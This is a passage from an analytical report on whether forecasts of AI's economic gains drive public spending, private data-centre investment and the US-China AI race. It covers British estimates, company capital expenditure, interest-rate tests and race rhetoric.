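The £47 billion seems to be the amount added each year on top of the previous years' gains, since it is 1.5% of £3.1 trillion, roughly what the British economy might average over the decade. Most readers would instead take it to mean that Britain would be £47 billion a year better off. After ten years of such increases, annual output would be about £470 billion higher, which is not far from the £550 billion that Public First calculated for Microsoft. The two headline figures look more than ten times apart mostly because one is a single year's increase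 and the other is the increase accumulated over the decade.

The IMF published its estimate early enough to have influenced Clifford's 50 recommendations, but the estimate does less to explain the government's spending decisions. In August 2024, shortly after quoting it, ministers shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that the previous government had announced, including an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh. They said their predecessors had never set the money aside. In June 2025 they revived the Edinburgh machine with up to £750 million. The estimate hadn't changed in between, so it can't explain the reversal. But the chancellor had loosened the limits on borrowing for investment, and Clifford had recommended a twentyfold increase in the country's public AI computing by 2030. Unlike the IMF's figure, his advice specified what the Treasury should buy and by when.

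The Spending Review of June 2025 gave £2 billion to the plan. That would look like a bargain whether the forecast gain were £47 billion a year or £4.7 billion, and a gain of £47 billion seems to justify spending £20 billion just as well. A forecast this large can't help a Treasury official choose between these amounts. She needs to know how much of the gain would be lost if the government spent less, and the IMF's estimate, which assumes full adoption, doesn't include that.

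British ministers also could not spend the predicted growth in advance, because chancellors base their budgets on forecasts from the independent Office for Budget Responsibility. In November 2025 it cut its forecast of medium-term productivity growth from 1.3% to 1.0% a year. Adding the IMF's full 1.5 points would have more than doubled that rate and given the chancellor far more tax revenue to plan with. Politicians can more easily base spending on an optimistic AI estimate in countries where the finance ministry writes its own growth forecast.

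By 2026 the government was citing the OECD instead of the IMF. DSIT's *Interim government response to the AI Champions AI adoption plans* used an OECD estimate that AI could raise productivity growth by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points, equivalent to £55 billion to £140 billion of extra output by 2030. The top figure is about three times the earlier £47 billion because it counts several years' accumulated gains. The growth rate behind it is lower, and on the same basis the IMF's figure would have been more than £200 billion after five years. The technology secretary's foreword still called for a response "every bit as ambitious" as the speed of AI. If the forecast had been driving the government's ambition, the lower estimate should have reduced that ambition, but it had no visible effect.

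### Britain's £45 billion of public-sector savings

Eight days after the launch of Clifford's plan, DSIT's *State of digital government review* (2025) put the savings and productivity benefits of fully digitising public services at more than £45 billion a year. This figure covers the money and staff time that public bodies could save. It isn't a forecast of GDP, though it is easily confused with the £47 billion. According to The Stack's *HMG sees £45 billion jackpot if it gets it right*, the consultancy Bain & Company delivered the review.

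The review didn't explain the calculation, and details came out over several months as members of Parliament and journalists asked for them. DSIT's *Electronic Government* (2025), a parliamentary answer from April, divided the total into £36 billion from automating routine tasks, £6 billion from reducing fraud and £4 billion from moving services online. Analysts had studied the civil service and scaled the results up to the whole public sector. This is a large extrapolation because civil servants are only about a tenth of public employees. Most of the others, such as nurses, teachers and police officers, spend less of the day on paperwork.

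DSIT also assumed that "100 percent of routine tasks and 10 percent of non-routine tasks" could be automated, as it told a parliamentary committee, according to Fudzilla's *UK's £45bn AI savings claim torn to shreds in parliament* (2025). Officials had estimated that 62% of the work of administrative assistants, the civil service's most junior grade, was routine. Government Transformation's *Government estimates AI could do 62% of administrative assistant's work* describes these figures, which the news site Politico obtained under freedom of information law. Adding a tenth of the remaining 38% brings the share of the job that DSIT's assumption counts as automatable to about 66%.

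According to DSIT's method note, quoted in the technology magazine Verdict, the analysis "does not assess the current feasibility" of automating these tasks with existing AI. The £36 billion figure is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a forecast. If public bodies found it worthwhile to automate only 23% of the work, the share that Acemoglu assumed for exposed tasks in the American economy, the figure would shrink to about £8 billion. Laura Gilbert, the government's former head of AI, told MPs that the method was "perfectly good" but also "a guess" because such savings are hard to measure, according to Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target*.

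The UK government began using the figure immediately. In a statement published by UK Parliament alongside the review, a minister said that failure to adopt new technology "costs the taxpayer £45 billion a year". This presents a possible future saving as a present loss, although the government would have to spend money on the technology before it could save any. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, used the figure in a March 2025 speech, as the law firm Pinsent Masons reported, and the government repeated it in a press release about a trial of Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot.

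The Spending Review, where the £45 billion figure would have mattered most, did not include it. When an MP asked why, Darren Jones, then the minister in charge of public spending, replied in HM Treasury's *Public Sector* (2025) that it was "a long-term estimate of the potential benefits". The departments' efficiency plans, published with the review, totalled about £8 billion or £9 billion. Nick Davies of the Institute for Government, a think tank, gave MPs that total in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) and called it much more reasonable. About three-quarters of the plans mentioned AI, but they gave little detail about which projects would save what.

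Davies also explained that the full sum was hard to use because only "cashable" savings, which reduce spending, can go into a budget. If software saves a nurse twenty minutes a day, her patients may get better care, but the hospital pays the same wages. Most public money goes on salaries and infrastructure, so saving £45 billion in cash would require big cuts to one or the other. If an employee costs £50,000 a year, the £36 billion from routine tasks equals the cost of 720,000 people. The chancellor, Rachel Reeves, had spoken of cutting the civil service by 10,000, which would save £0.5 billion on the same assumption.

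According to the April answer, a "sizable proportion" of the benefits should be cashable, but achieving them would take substantial investment, and DSIT was still working out how much. A department cannot appraise a project without knowing its cost, so the £45 billion figure fails the decision test even if it is accurate.

The timing is also weak evidence that the £45 billion estimate moved the government. Within days of the 2024 election, the new government had announced that it would bring its digital teams together. The Treasury minister commissioned HM Treasury's *Performance Review of Digital Spend* that August, five months before the estimate came out. *Governing in the Age of AI*, a 2024 paper from the Tony Blair Institute, had also estimated that existing technology could save up to £40 billion a year, so ministers could have made nearly the same speech without the figure from Bain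 and DSIT.

A later official estimate is far smaller. The UK government's *Digital and Data Benefits framework* reports an analysis that found £6.3 billion of potential annual savings from AI, including £1.1 billion in cost reductions. The earlier £45 billion estimate isn't directly comparable because it also covered ordinary digitisation, but £36 billion of it came from simplifying and automating work, which officials also hope to do with AI.

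### Influence that a budget line would miss

Forecasts could still influence governments in more diffuse ways. In May 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation that studies AI and society, published a briefing on claims about AI and public-sector productivity. It warned that such claims are shaping government policy and spending, as Markson (2026) reports in *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'*. According to Eichler (2026), the briefing also argues that a single estimate can drive decisions worth billions of pounds and lock in a choice of technology for years, and it raises concerns about industry's influence on the design of studies. What happened to the £45 billion figure suggests that this danger is greatest for estimates about particular products. An official deciding whether to buy Copilot licences can use a trial that measured minutes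 saved per person, but the results vary. One trial suggested a saving of nearly two working weeks a year, while the Department for Business and Trade found no clear gain in productivity.

Large claims about AI may also affect how much funding the Treasury thinks departments need. In October 2026 Olly Harvey-Rich of the Institute for Fiscal Studies, a research institute, published *Spending plans for public services are reliant on ever-more-ambitious productivity assumptions*. If a hospital's budget assumes savings from AI and the savings don't come, patients wait longer because of optimism about AI, even if no one used the £45 billion figure to set the budget. Proving that this had happened would require knowing how much of each department's assumed saving rests on AI. Also in October 2026, the Institute for Government was still asking the government to show where its figures had come from,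 in *The government should back up its impressive savings and efficiencies figures*.

*Rewiring the state* (2026), a report by MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, lists hype as one of four barriers to digital government, alongside old computer systems, dependence on a few suppliers and dependence on foreign technology. Its example of hype is the "supposed" £45 billion in savings. The committee argues that such projections damage the government's credibility, demoralise civil servants and encourage them to believe that over-optimism will be rewarded. If that is right, the estimate made the savings harder to achieve, because they depend on the people it discouraged. The committee relied on evidence from witnesses and did not measure morale, so the size of the effect is unknown.

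The UK government told a parliamentary committee that its financial systems don't allow it to publish each department's annual spending on digital projects (UK Parliament, *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation*, 2026). Without those figures, nobody outside government can check whether money moved towards digital projects after January 2025, let alone why.

### The forecasts that other governments quote

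Britain's documents are unusually easy to follow, but strategies from several governments allow a rougher comparison. Five well-known ones are the review of the British AI industry that Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti wrote for the government in 2017, the strategy of the Indian government's policy institute NITI Aayog, the European Commission's first AI policy paper, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and the plan of China's cabinet, the State Council.

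| Document | Published | Economic estimate it quotes |
|---|---|---|
| China, State Council plan | July 2017 | None, but it sets targets for the size of the AI industry |
| Britain, Hall–Pesenti review | October 2017 | Accenture: £630 billion added to the economy by 2035 |
| European Commission paper | April 2018 | McKinsey: €6.5 trillion to €12 trillion a year by 2025 |
| India, NITI Aayog strategy | June 2018 | Accenture: 1.3 points of extra annual growth by 2035 |
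| United States, AI Action Plan | July 2025 | None |

All three estimates came from consultancies. The European paper's estimate dates from 2013 and covers robots, self-driving vehicles and the automation of office work. It also counts benefits such as better health in old age, so it isn't a GDP forecast.

Hall and Pesenti's recommendations included 200 more doctoral places in AI and an industry-funded master's course for a first group of 300 students. These are sensible sizes for a programme of that kind. If Accenture's forecast had been half of its £630 billion, the reviewers would have had no reason to recommend 100 doctoral places instead. The forecast helped to explain why AI deserved a review, but the government had already commissioned one by then.

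India began planning a national AI programme within months of a growth forecast, which is some evidence of influence, but large funding came much later. Accenture published its estimate for India in late 2017, the finance minister asked NITI Aayog in February 2018 to lead the programme, and the strategy followed in June. The cabinet didn't approve the IndiaAI Mission, with about 104 billion rupees ($1.25 billion), until March 2024. By then the forecast was more than six years old, whereas ChatGPT had been available for sixteen months and governments elsewhere were competing for AI chips. The delay doesn't prove that the forecast had no effect, since ministries can argue about money for years, but it suggests that the forecast created little urgency.

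The European Commission's paper put private investment in AI in 2016 at about €2.4 billion to €3.2 billion in Europe, compared with €6.5 billion to €9.7 billion in Asia and €12.1 billion to €18.6 billion in North America. The Commission proposed raising European investment, public and private together, to at least €20 billion over the three years to the end of 2020. A planner can use this gap to judge roughly how much to ask for, which the €12 trillion figure doesn't allow. The comparison also shows who Europe's competitors are, and governments in the Fifth Generation and 5G cases responded most readily to news of a rival.

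The Trump administration's plan is the strongest counterexample to the idea that growth forecasts drive AI policy. It proposes faster permits for data centres and fewer regulations on the grounds that America must win a race, and it cites no estimates of AI's effect on GDP. The Council of Economic Advisers published its list of such estimates six months later, so the administration evidently didn't need them to choose its policy.

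Policies also differed more than forecasts did. The European Union, which expected gains in the trillions, spent the following years writing the AI Act, a law that restricts some uses of AI and imposes duties on the makers of risky systems. The Commission argued that people would adopt AI only if they trusted it. A British or Indian minister could have drawn the same conclusion from Accenture's figures. The size of the gain each government expected would have been little help in predicting which would regulate and which would hurry.

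### China's plan and PwC's report

On 27 June 2017, at a meeting in the Chinese city of Dalian, PwC launched *Sizing the prize*, which forecast a $7.0 trillion gain for China from AI. Later that summer, the State Council announced that China would lead the world in AI by 2030. This sequence alone doesn't show that the forecast persuaded Beijing to compete.

PwC's forecast could hardly have prompted China's national AI plan. The State Council's plan is dated 8 July 2017, eleven days after PwC's launch, and was made public on 20 July. Drafting a national strategy, consulting the ministries and getting the cabinet's approval takes longer than eleven days. Chinese officials had already published a three-year AI programme in May 2016, and the premier, Li Keqiang, had included AI in his annual report to the legislature in March 2017. Analysts usually give more weight to the victory of Google DeepMind's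 program AlphaGo over the Go champion Lee Sedol and the White House's reports on the future of AI, both in 2016.

The dates rule out PwC's report as an influence on the plan, but not every forecast. In April 2017, for example, the McKinsey Global Institute published a paper on China estimating that automation could add 0.8 to 1.4 percentage points to annual growth. Officials could have read the paper while they were finishing the plan. But it came after the premier's speech and almost a year after the three-year programme, so at most it could have encouraged people to continue what they had already begun.

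The plan's targets are also evidence against PwC's influence. The State Council wanted China's core AI industry to be worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030, and related industries 10 trillion yuan, or about $1.5 trillion at the time. The gain PwC forecast was nearly five times the larger target. The targets measure the size of certain industries and the forecast measures a gain across the whole economy, but if officials had borrowed PwC's forecast, the plan would probably show some trace of it.

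A target also works differently from a forecast, because provincial leaders could treat the 1 trillion yuan as an instruction and write local plans to meet it. Van Lente describes how promises become requirements, but here Beijing set the requirement without making a promise first.

### Choosing the policy first

These cases fit a simpler explanation than influence, in which a government decides what it wants to do about AI for its own reasons and an official then looks for a number that makes the decision sound responsible. Britain had many such reasons. Parker (2026) notes in *Measuring up* that the country has had stubbornly low productivity for at least two decades. The Treasury would have welcomed any technology that promised growth, even without the IMF's forecast.

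The explanation's own weakness is that it fits almost any evidence. If a minister quotes a forecast, we can say she was looking for support, and if she doesn't, we can say she didn't need it. The explanation is worth holding only if it predicts something that the influence story doesn't.

One clue to whether a forecast influenced a decision is where it first appears in the government's documents. An official who is using a forecast to decide will put it in the early papers that compare options and their costs, while one who needs a justification will add it near the end, and maybe only in the foreword and the press release. Drafts and internal emails could show which happened. Politico obtained the task estimates behind the £45 billion figure through a freedom of information request, and similar requests could ask when figures were added to a document.

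Revisions to forecasts are better evidence, because a policy driven by a forecast should change when the forecast rises or falls. Britain provides two small tests. The top growth estimate that ministers quote has fallen from 1.5 percentage points to 1.3, and an official estimate of savings from AI was £6.3 billion, after ministers had cited £45 billion for a year. Neither change seems to have reduced the government's enthusiasm. This favours the policy-first explanation only modestly, because governments also stick to plans that a forecast did inspire, if only to avoid embarrassment.

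The forecasts governments choose to quote also suggest what they use them for. In 2024 and 2025, ministers could have quoted anything from Acemoglu's 0.07% a year upwards. A government deciding how much to invest would want the whole range, because it needs the low end to judge what it might lose. British ministers instead quoted the top of a single estimate, the IMF's "up to" figure, as a government would if it wanted to persuade. In 2026 they quoted an OECD range, including its low end, which looks more like an honest attempt to inform, though it came after the main decisions.

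Governments sometimes change policy when they learn about research findings. In an experiment with more than 2,000 Brazilian municipalities, published in 2021, Jonas Hjort and three other economists invited randomly chosen mayors to a short session on research showing that reminder letters to taxpayers raised tax payments. The invited mayors' towns were later about 10 percentage points more likely than the others to use the letters. Because the economists chose the mayors at random, their existing preferences can't explain the difference.

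The Brazilian mayors learned what one cheap policy would do if they adopted it at home. A growth forecast estimates how much richer a country might become if millions of firms adopt AI, but not what any particular policy would add. Nobody has run a similar experiment with AI growth forecasts and officials who control budgets. Economists could do so fairly easily by giving some officials a high estimate, some a low one and some none, then asking each group to divide a fixed sum between AI and other priorities. If the three groups divided the money in the same way, there would be little reason to think the headline figures move governments.

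## Whether AI growth forecasts move private investment

Private spending on AI is easier to trace than public spending, because listed companies publish their capital expenditure every quarter and analysts question executives about it. Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, which for AI mostly means data centres, chips and power supply. Private spending is also far larger. Amazon's capital expenditure in less than a week exceeds the £2 billion that Britain's Spending Review gave to the country's AI plan.

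### The scale of the spending

Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, adds up the capital expenditure of Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and Google's parent company, Alphabet. In 2025 the five spent over $400 billion, more than four times the roughly $97 billion they had spent five years earlier. He projects more than $800 billion for 2026. The five companies would then be spending more than the cash their operations bring in for the first time, so they increasingly use leases, joint ventures and private lenders.

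Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, lists what the four largest spenders planned for 2026:

| Company | Plan in January | Plan in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | at least $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | at least $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

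In 2024 the four spent just over $200 billion, according to the journalist Sharon Goldman (2026). Amazon and Google have said they will spend considerably more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the whole American buildout will average 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, which would be a larger share than the country spent on its railway, electricity or motorway booms.

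### How much output the spending creates

A growth forecast could partly fulfil itself through the investment it prompts, because investment counts towards GDP. Suppose a bank forecasts that AI will add 1% to GDP, and companies respond by building data centres worth 1% of GDP. If otherwise idle domestic suppliers did all the work, the forecast would come true in the year of construction. But most of the equipment in American data centres is imported, and most American workers already have jobs, so the spending would add less than 1%.

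The Harvard economist Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimated how the recent rise in data-centre investment affected the American economy. He ran FRB/US, a 284-equation model of that economy used by the Federal Reserve's staff, with and without the rise. By the third quarter of 2026, data-centre investment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. He assumed that 75% of the extra went on imports, which leaves about 0.3% of GDP for American producers. In the simulation, the rise made GDP about 0.3% higher and unemployment about 0.1 percentage points lower.

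AI spending also affects the rest of the economy. Furman notes that employment was already about as high as the Federal Reserve thinks sustainable and inflation was above its target. The model therefore has the Federal Reserve raise interest rates, which discourages house building and other investment that depends on borrowing. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, though AI may not account for all of the fall.

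An earlier calculation by Furman suggested a much larger contribution to growth. Fortune (2025) reported that investment in information-processing equipment and software was 4% of American GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of GDP growth. That calculation compares how fast each part of spending grew, without subtracting imported chips or estimating what would have happened without the boom. Furman guessed at the time that, without the boom, lower interest rates and cheaper electricity would have let other industries make up about half of the difference. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) also found that the boom boosted demand substantially but contributed less to GDP growth once they subtracted imported hardware.

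Building data centres also adds to growth only while companies build more than they did the year before. A company that spends $50 billion this year and $50 billion next year keeps GDP at the higher level but adds nothing to next year's growth. In Furman's simulation, if the extra investment stays at 1.6% of GDP, its effect levels off at about 0.45% of GDP by the end of 2028. If the investment grows by another half a percent of GDP every year, the effect reaches about 0.7%, less than half of the gain in Anthropic's modest scenario for 2030. At the ratio he found, building could add a percentage point to growth every year only if data-centre spending rose by more than 4% of GDP every year, which would bring it to over 40% of GDP after ten years.

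A forecast for the whole world doesn't subtract imported chips, because they count as output in Taiwan or South Korea. But $800 billion is less than 1% of world output, and PwC's best scenario for 2035 is a 15% gain.

Expectations can also raise output through share prices. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, describes how optimism about AI has pushed up share prices, and how richer shareholders then spend more. This can happen without any data centres, as long as investors believe in future profits. When Furman added the stock market boom to his simulation, the total effect on GDP doubled to about 0.6%. Half of the simulated effect therefore depends on shareholders staying optimistic, so that half is the most likely to be self-fulfilling and the easiest to lose.

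None of this comes from higher productivity. Furman believes AI has begun to raise productivity slightly, but he calls the signs "debatable and not large" and left the effect out of the simulation. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that most firms still used AI lightly or not at all. They attribute the recent rise in American productivity growth mostly to changes that began before generative AI spread.

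CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that labour productivity grew by about 2.5% in the year to early 2026. Total factor productivity grew by only 0.07% once researchers at the San Francisco Federal Reserve had removed the effect of working existing staff and machines harder. Single-year figures for total factor productivity are noisy and economists often revise them, so 0.07% doesn't prove that AI contributed nothing, but it makes a large contribution so far unlikely.

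### What the companies are responding to

An executive might approve a new data centre because she expects AI to enlarge the whole economy, because she expects her own company to sell more, or because she fears that a competitor will build one first. Growth forecasts like PwC's bear directly only on the first reason, and there is little sign that it drives the spending. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median employee of an AI company expected no faster growth than the median economist did. The executives who set budgets may be more optimistic than the employees who answered, as Anthropic's Dario Amodei is. But Goldman Sachs had already published its 7% estimate by 2023, so something else must explain most of the increase in the four companies' spending from $200 billion in 2024 to a planned $720 billion in 2026.

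Sales are an obvious candidate for what drives this investment. Tom's Hardware reported early in 2026 that Google's cloud business, which rents computing to other companies, had added more than $100 billion to its $155 billion backlog of orders in a few months. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said a shortage of computers was holding the business back. If so, sales should have sped up as new data centres opened, and they did. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) put cloud revenue growth at 82% over the previous year, and Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) gives 103% for the following quarter. Nothing like this happened at the Swiss academic network that tripled its link to America in the 1990s.

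A rough calculation suggests that Google could justify its spending from these sales without any view about GDP. According to Fitzgerald, about 65% of its spending on computing infrastructure goes on servers and networking equipment, which last about six years, and the rest on buildings, which last between seven and forty. If the buildings last twenty years on average, $200 billion of investment loses about $25 billion of its value each year to wear and obsolescence. Google Cloud's revenue in the third quarter was $30.7 billion, about $15.6 billion more than a year earlier, or some $62 billion more over a full year. This extra revenue also has to cover electricity and staff, and some of the computers serve Google's own products.

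Other companies are relying more on sales they haven't made yet. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts in October that the company's cloud business could reach $1 trillion in annual revenue within five to ten years. Meta admitted that its Muse AI models are expensive to run, and expects them to become profitable only after it makes them more than ten times cheaper and its new products grow.

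Forecasts like Jassy's depend on assumptions about the whole economy. A trillion dollars is about 3% of current American GDP, and Amazon's customers, who are spread around the world, will pay that much only if the computing is worth at least as much to them. An executive who has never read a growth forecast may therefore be relying on an unstated one of her own.

Cloud companies' sales also depend partly on investors' optimism. Carollo and colleagues point out that AI laboratories buy or lease much of their computing from cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. If investors put $10 billion into a laboratory and it spends $8 billion on computing, the cloud company reports $8 billion of real revenue, which its executives can truthfully call demand. But some of that demand exists only because investors expect the laboratory to earn the money back.

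### The fear of falling behind

In July 2024, a Barclays analyst asked Pichai whether the industry was about to build too much. According to Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024), he replied that the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". He said Google could always find a use for spare computers, while failing to invest "to be at the front" would do much more harm. Google was then spending $13 billion a quarter, and it spent $51 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

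This attitude weakens the role of forecasts. Suppose a company is deciding whether to build $10 billion of extra capacity. If it builds and the customers don't come, it loses the $10 billion. If it doesn't build and they do come, it loses business worth $40 billion to its rivals. Building is then the better bet whenever the chance of strong demand is above 20%, so it would still be the right decision if the company's economists lowered their estimate from 70% to 30%.

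Pichai's remark fits race dynamics, but not all such remarks do. *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI* (Lake, 2026) quotes a Google executive as saying, "By the time you need it, it's too late." This could simply mean that data centres take years to build, which would be true even without competitors. Josh Bivens, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute think tank, attributes the heavy spending to a "race for first", in which many firms hope to be among the first whose AI products people adopt. His explanation is plausible, but it is an outsider's interpretation and doesn't show what the companies' boards discussed.

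The evidence of fear is better for companies that buy AI. In a survey of 2,000 chief executives that IBM published in 2025, 64% said the risk of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the value. They also reported that only a quarter of their AI projects had delivered the expected return. IBM sells AI and consulting, so it had an interest in the results, but the low success rate does not help it sell either. Only 37% of the executives thought it better to be "fast and wrong" than "right and slow", so many who felt the pressure to invest did not favor speed over being right.

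Ivan Yotzov, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and reported in February 2026 that more than 80% of firms had seen no effect of AI on productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives predicted that AI would raise their firms' productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Firms are therefore buying AI mainly because of what they expect it to do. Whether they buy out of hope or fear, cloud companies count the purchases as demand, which helps to justify building more data centres.

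Investors don't automatically reward AI spending. Fortune (2026) describes executives defending their budgets in April by pointing to large orders rather than economic forecasts. Of three companies that announced bigger budgets that month, only Google convinced investors that the money was paying off, according to Fortune's headline. In October, Amazon disappointed investors despite forecasting $1 trillion in revenue. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that fears about the spending helped cause a $1 trillion fall in the Nasdaq 100, an index of large, mostly technology companies. Investors who accepted a growth forecast at face value would presumably have welcomed more spending.

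Growth forecasts may matter more to the outside investors who now supply part of the money than to the companies' own executives. A pension fund that buys part of the debt on a data centre in Texas can't see the order book that Google's executives see, so it is more likely to depend on a bank's report about how AI will change the economy. The five companies now spend more than their operating cash flow, so they need more lenders of this kind. Nobody seems to have measured how much these lenders rely on growth forecasts.

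### The interest-rate test

Share prices reflect what investors expect from particular companies, while interest rates may reflect what they expect from the whole economy. Interest rates can also be used to check whether investors believe the most extreme growth forecasts. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed this test in an online essay and developed it in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023).

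Someone who expects to be ten times richer in twenty years has little reason to save now. She would rather borrow against her future income and spend some of it today. If most people expected this, there would be many borrowers and few lenders, and interest rates would have to rise until enough people were willing to lend. The same happens if people expect AI to kill everyone, because savings are useless to the dead. A standard formula combines the two:

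$$r \approx \rho + \theta g + m$$

Here $r$ is the real interest rate (after inflation), $\rho$ is people's impatience, $g$ is the expected growth of consumption per person, and $m$ is the yearly chance of extinction. $\theta$ measures how quickly extra spending loses its appeal as people get richer. If $\rho$ is 1% and $\theta$ is 1, the real interest rate should be about 3% when people expect ordinary growth of 2%, and about 21% when they expect growth of 20%.

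Actual rates are far below that. When the essay appeared in January 2023, the US government could borrow for thirty years at a real rate of about 1.5%. During 2025 the rate was mostly around 2.5%. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI is unlikely in the next thirty to fifty years or bond investors are badly wrong about it. Slightly higher growth expectations could explain the one-point rise since 2023, but so could government borrowing or technology companies' demand for money.

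Low real interest rates rule out that investors are confident of explosive growth, but not that they see a 10% chance of it. Suppose investors think there is a 10% chance that growth will be 2% for ten years and then 20% for the next twenty, and a 90% chance that it will stay at 2%. With the same impatience and $\theta$, a government promise to pay $100 in thirty years is worth about $41 today if growth stays at 2% and about $1 if the boom comes. The probability-weighted average is about $37, which implies a real interest rate of 3.3%, compared with 3.0% if nobody expected a boom. If investors saw a 50% chance of a boom, the rate would be 5.2%.

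Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises a different objection, that the effect on interest rates depends on the kind of growth. If growth means more of the same goods, an extra dollar in 2050 will be worth less to people who already have plenty. If it means new goods, such as a cure for dementia, the dollar may be worth more than it is now, and it would make sense to save now. Interest rates could then stay low, or even fall, as a boom approached. Fear of extinction may not raise rates much either, because people plan for the futures in which they survive.

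*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) gives a reason to expect the opposite. In its model, AI takes over people's jobs, and each household's share of the income from that automated work depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. Households, rather than companies, therefore race to build up wealth before then, and few will lend at low rates when they could use the money to secure a larger share. One-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without the competition. Rates that high would be hard to miss, so either few people expect such a future or few are acting on it.

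Bond investors can be wrong, and someone who is sure they are can bet against them. Leopold Aschenbrenner did this in a sense when he started an investment fund after writing his essay on AI. But a bet on interest rates in the 2040s could lose money for years before it paid off, and a fund's clients may withdraw their money before then.

The evidence from the two markets can be reconciled. Furman calculates that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American listed companies since ChatGPT came out in 2022. Their value more than tripled, while the rest of the market rose by about half. Investors who expect a few companies to earn enormous profits, partly by taking business from others, would produce this pattern without expecting unusually fast GDP growth. If so, private investment depends much more on forecasts of which companies will profit most than on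 forecasts of GDP growth.

### The expectation loop and the real one

Optimism can sustain itself for a time, for example when investors take chipmakers' rising profits as proof that they were right to expect growth. Another feedback loop doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs being right in advance. AI helps a business produce more, the business pays for AI from its earnings, and the AI company spends that money on more computing, which makes its next model better.

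*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models several ways AI might speed up its own development, including an economic loop in which better AI raises output and companies then invest more in AI. The loop's strength is the product of the strengths of its links, so one weak link makes the whole loop weak. Suppose a 10% improvement in AI raises output by 1%, companies respond by spending 1% more on computing, and that extra computing improves AI by 0.5%. The second improvement is one-twentieth as large as the first, and the process soon fades. It would speed up by itself only if each improvement led to a larger one.

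Cunningham and colleagues focus on a shorter loop, in which better AI does more of the work of AI research. They estimate that this loop becomes self-sustaining if a one-point rise on a common index of AI capability makes researchers at least 15% more productive. The figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, but they say it has been rising and don't rule out its reaching 15% in the near future. They also distinguish AI's skill at AI research from its skill at other work in the economy, so the research loop could speed up while GDP hardly moved.

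Company accounts show roughly which loop is paying for the computers. Xinhua reports that Google Cloud made an operating profit of $11.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That would have covered about a fifth of Alphabet's $51.4 billion capital expenditure. Counting AI's contribution to Google's search business would raise that share, and excluding cloud work unrelated to AI would lower it. Much of the remaining money came from advertising. By Fitzgerald's count, the cash the four largest spenders had left after their investments fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. The real loop is running and getting stronger, but the companies are spending much more than it generates.

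### What a bust would change

Furman's model predicts that if the data-centre boom and the gains in AI shares both disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. That would be unpleasant, but much milder than a recession. Furman leaves open whether the model is right about this.

The way companies are borrowing is one reason to doubt a model that assumes a bust would be a boom in reverse. Such a model may miss losses that spread from one lender to another. Suppose a developer borrows $800 million to build a $1 billion data centre and leases it to a single AI company. If the company leaves, the developer has a building full of ageing chips that may be worth less than the loan. Van Nieuwerburgh lists dependence on a few tenants, obsolete equipment and uncertain resale values among the risks, and adds that the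 new financing arrangements make it hard to see who owes what.

IMF (2026), an article in the fund's magazine, asks whether AI investment is a short-lived bubble or a lasting productivity boom like that of the 1990s. It could be both, as it was in the 1990s. American productivity kept growing quickly for several years after Internet shares collapsed in 2000, and Internet traffic kept doubling during the glut of fibre-optic cable. A crash in 2027 would wipe out the growth that came from construction and share prices, but it would be little evidence for or against PwC's or Goldman Sachs' forecasts for the 2030s.

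The way a bust unfolded would help show what had driven the boom. If orders for computing fell and companies stopped building, even though banks hadn't changed their growth forecasts, the companies' own sales had driven it. If companies kept building while their data centres were empty, fear of being the first to stop had driven it. Growth forecasts would look important only if banks lowered them and lenders withdrew while order books were still full.

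## Whether growth forecasts feed the US-China race and weaken safeguards

Cloud companies can check their expectations against their sales every quarter, but the US and Chinese governments have no similar way to check each other's intentions, such as how badly Beijing wants to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) first or what Washington would do if it won. Each side has to guess from the other's speeches, budgets and export rules, so talk of a race can change what each thinks the other is doing.

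### How talk of a race could start one

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote their paper in November 2017, four months after China's cabinet published its AI plan. They worried that race rhetoric would encourage people to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely, and they looked for ways of describing AI that would favour cooperation. They thought the rhetoric had some basis, since companies were already competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

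*Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an essay collection from the Bennett School of Public Policy, goes further, warning that the idea of a race is powerful because it can fulfil itself, whether or not it is accurate. Verity Harding, a contributor and former head of policy at the AI company DeepMind, argues that leaders who believe they are in a life-or-death race will act accordingly, and because nobody knows where the finish line is, their only rule will be "don't slow down, and don't help anyone else speed up" (Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*).

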